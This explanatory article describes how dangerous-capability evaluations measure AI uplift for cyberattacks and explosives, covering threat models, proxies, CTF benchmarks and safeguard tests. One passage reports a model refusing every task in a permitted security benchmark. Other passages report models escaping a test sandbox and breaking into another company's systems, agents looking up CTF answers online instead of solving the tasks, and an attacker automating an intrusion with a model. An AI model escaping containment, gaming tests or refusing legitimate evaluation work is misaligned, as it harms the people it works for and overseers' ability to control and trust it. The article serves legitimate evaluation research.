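# Misuse of code-writing AI models for cyberattacks and explosives instructions: what capability evaluations can show

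## How could a model that writes code or answers technical questions help someone do harm?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or building explosive devices. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests, often before a company releases a new model. A single general-purpose model could assist with either harm because it can both write software and answer technical questions, but how its output could lead to actual damage differs greatly between the two.

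### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Developers train it on billions or trillions of examples rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the numbers in a large network until the predictions improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, this initial training takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. One method rewards it for correct answers that a computer can check, which suits mathematics and programming particularly well.

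On its own, a model only returns text, so a person who asks it for a program has to copy the program, run it and work out what went wrong. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. The connecting software runs the model's commands and returns the results as text, which the model uses to write its next command. This cycle can repeat many times without a person reading the steps in between. An agent's usefulness to an attacker therefore depends much less on what the attacker is able to carry out than a chat model's does.

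### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

Many intrusions begin with an existing flaw in a system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. This includes more than programming errors, since a correct program can also be vulnerable if an administrator sets it up carelessly.

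Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a page of basic definitions, describes an exploit as a tool, such as a piece of software, that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch removes or reduces the vulnerability. NIST's *zero day attack* entry defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware or software vulnerability. The vulnerability itself is commonly called a zero-day because its maintainers have had zero days to fix it. Zero-days are valuable to attackers because even a careful owner has no patch to install, though older vulnerabilities remain useful wherever owners patch late.

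Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate skills. Some flaws can only crash a program. Modern software also puts further barriers around its riskier parts, so an attacker may need several exploits in sequence to achieve anything. A model's score on finding flaws therefore doesn't measure how far the model could take an attack.

### Three kinds of help

A model can supply information, correct a person's mistakes, or do the work itself.

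Supplying information is the most familiar of these, and the hardest to judge from the answer alone, because an alarming answer may repeat what a library book contains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers this problem for biological and chemical weapons, where much of the relevant information is already on the internet, and concludes that models let novices find and understand that information faster than searching would. Novices mostly gain time and comprehension, and people who already know the field gain less.

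A model can also help someone work out why an attempt failed. Written instructions usually describe how a procedure goes when nothing fails, but a person whose attempt has failed needs to know which step went wrong. Experts learn to recognise this through practice, and researchers call such knowledge tacit because people rarely write it down. Models have acquired some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A novice would still have to notice the failure and describe it well enough for the model to diagnose it correctly.

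A model can help by carrying out steps that the person would otherwise have needed skill, time or accomplices to complete. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in at critical decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked for an intrusion. Carter Musheno recounts the case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

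This third kind of help has no close equivalent for explosive devices. A model can explain and troubleshoot, but a person has to obtain and handle the materials.

### Why code differs from physical instructions

The larger difference between the two domains is in how answers can be checked. A computer can run a piece of code and show immediately whether it worked. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from the hosting site GitHub, and used this kind of checking to test it on 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem had an average of 7.7 automatic tests, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

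The researchers wanted to know how often at least one of several attempts would succeed. For each problem they generated n = 200 attempts, counted the number c that passed, and estimated the chance of a success within k attempts as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the 200 are all failures. They then averaged the result over the problems. Suppose that only 2 of the 200 attempts are correct. A single attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, yet the formula gives about a 75 percent chance that a batch of 100 contains a working solution. An unreliable model becomes a fairly reliable one, provided that something can pick out the attempt that works.

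Chen and colleagues also measured how well a model does without tests to check its answers. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7 percent of the problems in one attempt. When it made 100 attempts per problem and the researchers used the tests to select one, it solved 77.5 percent. When they instead selected the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5 percent. Selecting with the tests therefore added 33 percentage points. An agent that runs its own code has the same advantage whenever success leaves a clear sign, and it can also use error messages to repair failed attempts.

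Instructions for a physical device come with no such check. The model has only the information that the person tells or shows it, and the person may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A hundred answers are of little use to someone who cannot choose among them, and trying them out would be slow and expensive and, with explosives, could kill the person doing it. Even in programming, where a novice can at least run the program, Chen and colleagues warned that Codex might suggest solutions that "superficially appear correct" and that novices were especially exposed to this.

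In a biology study cited by Musheno, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 percent of the group with the model.) But when 153 participants did laboratory work in a trial of models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage task. A trial of that size could have missed a modest effect, and models have improved since, but the two results together are still good evidence that a better written plan does not automatically lead to a finished product. How far this applies to explosives depends on how difficult the hands-on steps are in each field.

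The contrast has limits on both sides. Code that works on a test machine may fail against a real target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results from tests in which models can read a program's source code do not reliably transfer to settings where the attacker cannot. A remote network also gives less feedback than a local program, and failed attempts may alert its defenders. On the physical side, models that accept video and audio can observe more of what a person is doing, which narrows the gap. A trained chemist or engineer can also judge answers that a beginner would have to take on trust.

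### Uplift and baseline

These kinds of help matter little if the person could have done as well without the model. The baseline is what a person could do with the other tools and sources they already have, and uplift is how much more they achieve with the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers, applies the same idea but calls it marginal risk, the additional or novel risk of misuse that a model introduces.

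The baseline depends on who the person is. Musheno compares the money, expertise, materials, equipment and accomplices a person already has to rungs on a ladder, and a harmful outcome becomes feasible when the ladder is tall enough to reach it. A model adds rungs, and the same rung may be decisive for one person and useless to another. An evaluation therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause the harm, by what route, and which step now stops them. Experts still disagree about whether AI mostly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mostly lets unskilled people attempt things they couldn't before.

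The U.S. AI Safety Institute also stresses that serious harm usually requires a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose a person has a 10 percent chance of getting a technical design right and, independently, a 5 percent chance of obtaining the materials. The chance of both is 0.5 percent. If a model raises the first figure to 90 percent, the chance of both rises to 4.5 percent, an increase of ninefold, or four percentage points. Better advice on the design alone could never raise it above 5 percent, which is why the institute suggests that controls on physical materials may do more to determine real-world risk than the model does. Much of a cyberattack is digital, so fewer of its steps limit a model's effect in this way.

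### What a model can do and what it will do

Most companies train their models to decline harmful requests, add filters that block certain questions or answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. These safeguards affect what a model will do for a given user, but they do not determine what it is able to do. A model that declines to write an exploit may still be capable of writing one, and a model that agrees may produce something that does not work.

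The distinction matters in practice because a model can lose its safeguards after release and still be able to help someone do harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes safeguards against misuse as often brittle, and says that few techniques exist for judging whether they would hold up under real conditions. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its files and modify them to remove many of the safeguards altogether.

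Willingness to help a criminal is also different from misalignment, which means that a model does not behave as its developers and users intend. CSIS's guide points out that a model can be dangerous simply by obeying the wrong person. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both capability and misalignment, since the models had the skill to break in and used it in a way their operators had not intended.

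### Dual use: the Firefox case

A capability is dual-use when it can be used both to protect and to attack. The standard example in computer security is finding vulnerabilities, as in a search of the Firefox web browser in early 2026.

Anthropic used its Claude models to look for flaws in Firefox and sent what it found to Mozilla, which maintains the browser. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla judged 22 of them to be security flaws, 14 of high severity. The other 90 or so described faults such as crashes and logic errors. Mozilla acknowledged in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* that AI-assisted bug reports have a mixed record and that false alarms have burdened volunteer projects. These reports were more useful because each security bug came with a minimal test case, a short input that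 reproduced the problem. Mozilla's engineers confirmed the findings and fixed them before attackers could exploit them.

An attacker would have wanted those same test cases. Anthropic then tested whether Claude could also write exploits for the flaws, and in a few cases it wrote a crude one. Anthropic stressed that these exploits worked only in a test environment from which it had removed some of a modern browser's protections, including the sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage when one component fails. Firefox as people normally use it would have stopped them. But the same flaws would have been found if criminals had run the search, so the good outcome depended on who had the results and on the flaws being fixed before anyone exploited them.

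### What OpenAI judged possible in 2021 and 2022

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI raised this dual-use problem in the paper that introduced Codex. In a hazard analysis, they noted that finding vulnerabilities has defensive uses but is also a precursor to exploitation. In their tests, Codex was worse at finding flaws than even rudimentary scanning tools, and the researchers found no case in which it gave better or more efficient results. It was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write pieces that might fit into a larger one. They concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

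This was already a judgement about uplift over conventional hacking tools. The researchers also expected that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding the flaws that scanners miss, which depend on what a program is supposed to do. An example is a failure to check whether a user has permission for an action.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind the analysis. The method comes from the engineering of safety-critical systems, where analysts grade each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combined grade determines the response. A hazard graded 2B is unacceptable and requires immediate correction, whereas one graded 1E is acceptable after management review.

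Such grades require some idea of what the system can do, which nobody had for a new kind of model, so Khlaaf and colleagues first assessed Codex's abilities. The model could handle two or three interacting variables but did poorly with four or more. It failed at programs whose parts must run at the same time without interfering with one another, and it could not plan software that spanned several modules. Chen and colleagues had found a similar weakness, in that each further operation chained into a request cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

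Khlaaf and colleagues considered several hazards, including a layman using such a model to build complex aerospace, nuclear or defence technology. Their sample table gave a 1E to the hazard of state actors or others building weapons or aerospace systems with the model's help. It gave a 2B, a more urgent rating, to Codex's tendency to continue a programmer's buggy code with more bugs. They added that the risk from malicious laymen "may increase as the model advances".

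Models have since gone far beyond what either group observed. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) described how models had become better at finding zero-days in real software. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI companies support. In the summer of 2024, an agent found and patched a vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, on its own. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found 15 zero-days with the leading models of the day, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Meserole said that by June 2026 leading agents could perform complex security tasks autonomously, including finding new vulnerabilities. He also reported that attackers linked to several states, and relatively unskilled criminals, were already using such models.

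In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues gave weapons systems an "improbable" rating because Codex could not write code beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. Models no longer have that limitation. An analyst defending the same rating today would have to base it on the need for materials, facilities and practical skill, none of which the original justification mentioned.

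## How is a dangerous-capability evaluation designed?

Nobody can safely measure whether a model would help someone carry out a real attack, so designers of dangerous-capability evaluations test it on a safe substitute. They describe an attacker, identify the step that currently stops that person, and choose a safe task that resembles the step. They then try to get the model's best performance on the task, score it, and compare the score with a threshold. Each choice rests on an assumption, and an early mistake can make an accurate score irrelevant to the real risk.

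### From a threat model to a threshold

The threat model comes first because it determines what would count as help to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, advises developers to set out the steps in an attack, in order, and the tools, skills and resources the attack requires. For example, a developer might worry about a lone attacker with a little programming experience and a month to spare who wants to break into a mid-sized company's network. The developer is then assuming that such people would attempt this and would go about it in the way the developer expects.

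Many developers describe the attacker only vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic, which builds coding models, described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Zhang wants developers to specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, two companies can both report how much a model helps novices but define "novice" very differently.

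The designers next look for the step that now stops this attacker. The Frontier Model Forum calls a test of such a step a bottleneck assessment. Its examples for cyberattacks include finding a zero-day vulnerability and developing complex malware, and evaluators test whether the model does these significantly better than attackers' existing resources. This approach assumes that experts have found the real obstacle and that the attacker has no way around it. An attacker with a stolen password, for example, may not need a zero-day. A test of explosives knowledge has the same weakness if the real obstacle is obtaining materials.

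Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack a hospital or build a bomb, so they need a safer task as a proxy. For the attacker imagined above, it might be breaking into a purpose-built server with a planted flaw. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking proxies statistically. It suggests, for example, that scores on a proxy should predict scores on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in those scores. This requirement is modest, and it omits the most important comparison, between the proxy and the dangerous task itself, because nobody can run that task.

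*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper about models that recognise when someone is testing them, distinguishes a proxy's construct validity (whether it measures the intended ability) from its ecological validity (whether its setting resembles real use). The server with the planted flaw lacks construct validity if the model remembers the solution from its training data, and ecological validity if real servers, unlike this one, have people watching them.

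The evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They give the model tools, instructions and a token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt), and they assume that an attacker could not get much more from the same model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite tests in which hacking agents kept improving as their token use grew by orders of magnitude. A score obtained with a small budget may therefore be accurate for that model with those tools and that budget, but far too low as a measure of the model's general hacking ability.

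Scoring also involves a decision about the attacker. As with Codex, a model that usually fails a task may still solve it at least once in many attempts. Zhang asks whether success within five attempts or within a hundred better suits a given attacker, and the answer depends on how many failures that attacker can tolerate. Scores can also be too high or too low. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that looked up answers in online blogs during capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden piece of text. They also cite a scoring bug that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent on another set of tasks. They recommend reading the logs, which record each step an agent took, as well as counting passes and failures.

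The last step is to compare the results with a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' cyber thresholds concern either large gains for non-experts or attacks that a model can complete without people. Several thresholds use words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which developers have to interpret. Developers also have to decide what to compare the model with, and the Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question. If the baseline includes last year's models, each new model may seem to add little even while the total help from models keeps growing.

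The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging several kinds of evidence together because no single result is likely to be conclusive, though it concedes that the right combination remains unclear. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object to the whole approach, arguing that a capability score is a poor substitute for an estimate of harm. A company that adds precautions when a model crosses a threshold has not measured the original risk, so it cannot tell how much the precautions reduced it.

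### Four kinds of test

The proxy can take several forms. As a rule, the more closely a test resembles a real attack, the more it costs.

| Test | What a high score can establish | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows relevant facts or can reason about a described problem | Whether anyone could act on the answers | Low: a computer can put the questions and grade many of them |
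| Isolated tasks | The model can carry out a particular technical step | Whether it can choose the step unprompted and connect it to others | Moderate: each task needs a sealed environment and tools |
| End-to-end scenarios | The model can plan and complete a chain of steps | Whether the chain would work against real defenders | High: engineers have to build a whole simulated network |
| Trials with human participants | People do better with the model than without it | Whether the participants and the task resemble the real threat | Highest: a study needs recruits, comparison groups and often months |

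Knowledge questions are easy to run but can take a lot of work to write. Zhang cites a virology test whose 322 questions came from researchers with doctoral-level training. Such tests are most useful for screening, because a model that cannot answer questions about a field is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. High scores are harder to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum warns of contamination, when a model has seen the questions or answers in training, and of saturation, when models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

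Isolated tasks provide direct evidence of skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends them for judging whether a model can devise attacks that a skilled human would recognise as effective. But the evaluators tell the model what to look for, and a real attacker has to work that out. Companies also equip their agents differently, which makes their results difficult to compare. A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether an agent can plan across many steps and recover from setbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such a network usually has no defenders, so an agent may succeed there only because nobody is trying to detect it.

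Only a trial with human participants measures uplift directly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. They define the uplift ratio as

U = HAI / H

where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H the performance of people without it. The model-only condition shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose people alone score 10, the model alone scores 45, and people with the model score 50. Uplift is fivefold, but the combination beats the model alone by only 11 percent, so the participants are mostly passing on its work. If people alone score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

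The number of people a trial needs depends on how often they succeed without the model, as well as on the ratio by which the model raises that rate. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. By a standard approximation, detecting that improvement takes about 28 people per group if the model raises the success rate from 10 to 50 percent, but about 470 per group if it raises the rate from 1 to 5 percent. The larger number is probably more realistic, because novices rarely succeed at anything resembling a serious attack. A smaller trial may find no significant difference even if the model has an effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers test whether the effect lies within limits they set in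 advance.

A well-run trial can still measure a weak proxy for real-world ability. Zhang describes one in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices who had only internet search. The comparison group makes this good evidence of uplift in answering questions, but the trial doesn't show that participants could have done the laboratory work. Trials are also slow relative to the pace of model releases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift varies with benchmark scores, then running new trials only as spot checks or when the estimate is worrying. This works as long as the relationship between scores and uplift holds for new models.

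Companies supplement these tests with red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour. A good specialist may find abilities that nobody thought to test. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that reports of these exercises rarely include a baseline, so readers can seldom tell how much the model added.

### Why capability tests run with the safeguards off

A test with the safeguards on cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and declines to use it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with chemistry tests of four models of the time. Multiple-choice questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused them, measured knowledge, and an open-ended version measured how often the models complied with dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of the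 multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50 percent of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but answered only 45 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Judged on compliance alone, o1 and Gemini would have looked equally safe, although o1 would have been more useful to someone who got past the safeguards.

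This is why *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends testing models without safeguards to prepare for the worst case. In their risk estimates, Murray and colleagues likewise assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities because they have either defeated its safeguards or modified an open-weight model.

Developers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. They assume that it is otherwise much the same as the version they will release. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* questions this assumption, because training a model to answer harmful requests may change its behaviour more broadly, even making it respond harmfully to innocent questions. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing before and after developers add safeguards,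 and again as close to release as possible, since late training can improve a model's abilities.

Evaluators test safeguards separately from capabilities, to measure how reliably the safeguards keep a determined user from getting harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this alongside its capability tests, according to its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Evaluators can examine one component, such as a filter, or attack the whole system as the public will use it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing the whole system is more realistic and can reveal weaknesses that tests of single components miss.

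Evaluators measure a filter's recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Its recall is 95 percent, but it also stops almost 10,000 harmless requests, so its precision is below 1 percent. A safeguard test therefore needs many harmless requests, unlike a capability test.

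Capability benchmarks lose their value as models reach the maximum score. Safeguard tests can stay useful for longer, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but safeguards may weaken as attackers learn new ways around them, so developers have to keep testing them after release. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses how to turn such results into decisions, with an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

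### Early proposals and tests, 2023 and 2024

Much of this approach goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper separates dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence and weapons acquisition.

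Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. The rule is cautious because it deliberately ignores how likely misuse is, so a test result does not predict whether misuse will happen. They wanted tests to span a wide range of difficulty, so that developers could see when a model was nearing a threshold, and to cover models with and without outside tools.

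They acknowledged that the method is limited because researchers may not think of every route to harm and a model may have undiscovered abilities. They gave the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. At the time there was little testing to build on. OpenAI and outside testers had examined GPT-4's cybersecurity skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals, and the group ARC Evals had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread copies of themselves.

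Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues), which put dangerous-capability testing into practice. The Frontier Model Forum classifies the paper's cyber tests as capture-the-flag exercises and knowledge questions. A year later, a Google DeepMind team with some of the same members cited the paper as an example of cyber-range exercises and of forecasting studies, in which people predict a model's effect on real operations. The different labels suggest that the terminology was still unsettled.

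### Google DeepMind's framework for cyberattacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, thought that cyber evaluations had become a collection of skill tests without a clear connection to real attacks. Defenders cannot tell from a high score on a puzzle what they need to protect. The team argued that the main danger from AI was that it could drastically cut the cost of work that once needed months of expert labour, allowing many more people to attempt it.

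The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues has four stages. Researchers assemble a set of typical attacks, identify the phases that demand the most resources from attackers, design tests for those phases, and combine the results into a score for how much a model could reduce the resources needed. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. Murray and colleagues later objected that some of these types do not describe a whole attack, since phishing, for example, is only one step.

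To find the expensive phases of a cyberattack, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen major past attacks. For each phase, the experts estimated the direct expenses and the days of work for a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000. On average, preparing the attack's tools made up about 36 percent of the total cost, reconnaissance (learning about the target) about 19 percent, and installing software on the victim's systems about 3 percent.

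The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's resources. This definition is generous, since an attack that used equal resources in each of seven phases would have seven bottlenecks. Basing the estimates on a skilled specialist matters more. A specialist may need a month for a task that a beginner could not complete with any amount of money, so the estimates are a better guide to how AI could save experts money than to what it could newly enable beginners to do.

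Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, with a limit of 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40 percent of the challenges that involved avoiding detection and about 6 percent of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities, although evaluators had focused more on exploitation. The researchers concluded that the model did not give attackers breakthrough abilities. Much stronger models have since surpassed that result, but the method does not depend on it. The researchers reported success rates and a chart of potential savings, but left the analysis unfinished, with no figure for how much money the model would save an attacker.

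### A worked example: why the weak stage matters most

Probabilities make the reasoning behind bottlenecks easier to see. Imagine an attack with five stages, all of which have to succeed, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If the stages are independent, the chance of overall success is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percent. If a model raises the weak stage from 0.2 to 0.6, the total triples to about 39 percent. If it instead makes one of the strong stages perfect, the total rises by only a ninth, to about 15 percent. Even perfecting all four strong stages would bring it only to 20 percent.

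Raising a stage's probability of success from p to q multiplies the overall probability of success by q/p. Improving a stage that already succeeds 90 percent of the time therefore adds little, while improving one that succeeds 20 percent of the time could raise the overall probability as much as fivefold. An evaluator who can afford only one good test should use it on the weakest stage. Averaging a model's scores across all five stages would be misleading, because a large gain at one stage matters far more than the same total gain spread over the others.

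The costs of an attack's phases add instead of multiplying, so if one phase takes 36 percent of the budget, making it free saves only 36 percent. A cheaper attack may still lead to many more attempts, which is why Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage separately from the chance of success.

### When the stages are not independent

The multiplication above assumes that the five stages succeed or fail independently. Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar simplification by estimating costs phase by phase and grouping their test results by skill, which says little about how a change in one phase affects the others. Given only the separate success rates, the overall chance of success in the example could be anything from 0 to 20 percent. It is 20 percent if the strong stages always succeed when the weak one does. After the weak stage improves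 to 0.6, the range is 20 to 60 percent. The model has probably helped, but the claim that it tripled the danger depends on assuming that the stages are independent.

Murray and colleagues avoid the assumption by multiplying conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Here s₁ means that the first stage succeeds, and P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did. The formula is correct however the stages are related. The conditional probabilities are hard to obtain, because an isolated task measures how a model performs from a fresh start rather than after it has completed the earlier stages.

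Success at one step of an attack can make success at later steps more likely. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who must move between several machines and can reuse a method that worked once. If each of three moves had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all three would succeed only 12.5 percent of the time. If whatever worked for the first move always worked for the others, all three would succeed 50 percent of the time. An early step can also make later ones harder, for example when a clumsy move alerts the defenders.

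A stage may also offer more than one route. Suppose two independent methods each have a 20 percent chance of getting an attacker past the weak stage. If the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is

0.2 + 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.36

but it remains 20 percent if there is time or opportunity for only one. Murray and colleagues therefore mark whether an attacker needs every technique, can try them all, or has to choose. A model that speeds up the work could move an attacker from one choice to several attempts, and so weaken a bottleneck without improving any single method.

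A better model may improve several stages together. Murray and colleagues partly account for this by asking experts to estimate each stage's probability of success for a given benchmark score, so that a more capable model changes the estimates for all the relevant stages at once. They still treat each stage as a success or failure, which leaves out partial progress. End-to-end scenarios test the dependence between stages more directly, because the agent has to continue from whatever its earlier steps achieved. Evaluators can compare the agent's success rate over the whole chain with the product of its success rates on the separate stages. A large gap suggests that the stages depend on one another.

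## What do isolated hacking tasks show?

Most published measurements of AI hacking ability come from isolated tasks, in which a model has to find or exploit a weakness in a sealed environment. In 2024 the best models could solve only the easier puzzles. By 2026 the best models were solving nearly all the puzzles, and researchers had moved on to testing models on real flaws in widely used software.

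### How a capture-the-flag task works

In capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, each challenge hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness that competitors must find and exploit. Scoring is simple because a program can compare the submitted text with the answer, and a competitor who submits the right text has almost certainly exploited the weakness.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 40 of these challenges, taken from four recent competitions for professionals. They cover six categories, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Each task consists of a description, some files and a program that checks the answer. The agent types commands on a Linux machine, and some tasks also include a server to attack. In one of these, the agent receives a copy of a website's code with a dummy flag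 in it. The real flag is on the server, so the agent has to use what it learns from the code to break in.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every task and ran it automatically to confirm that the task was solvable. They divided the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the weakness, to see how far an unsuccessful agent had got. In one run GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. For the usual Cybench score, agents work without these questions and get credit only for the flag.

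The researchers measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. These are the fastest teams' times, so most people would need longer. Of the eight models tested in 2024, four solved tasks that had taken the first team up to 11 minutes, and none solved a harder one without help.

Newer models can solve almost all the tasks in the test. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an article from a company that tests models for security risks, reports that the best Cybench scores rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model.

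In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave several models three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.1 percent of the time and cost $1.16 per solved task. Nearly all its failures were refusals. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, reached 86.4 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because its safeguards led it to refuse every task.

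Models have also done well in live competitions. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered GPT-5 in elite CTF events. It finished 25th in one of the hardest events of the year, ahead of 93 percent of the human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world.

### AISI's results by difficulty

The UK's AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and groups its own CTF tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73 percent of the time.

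Mythos Preview completed more than 85 percent of the apprentice-level tasks, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. The small gap between the two figures would probably be wider with equal token budgets, because AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on practitioner and expert tasks but only 2.5 million on the easier ones.

Irregular found a similar jump on its own tasks, which it keeps private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. On its hard tasks, leading models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data, and improvements in the software that connects models to their tools.

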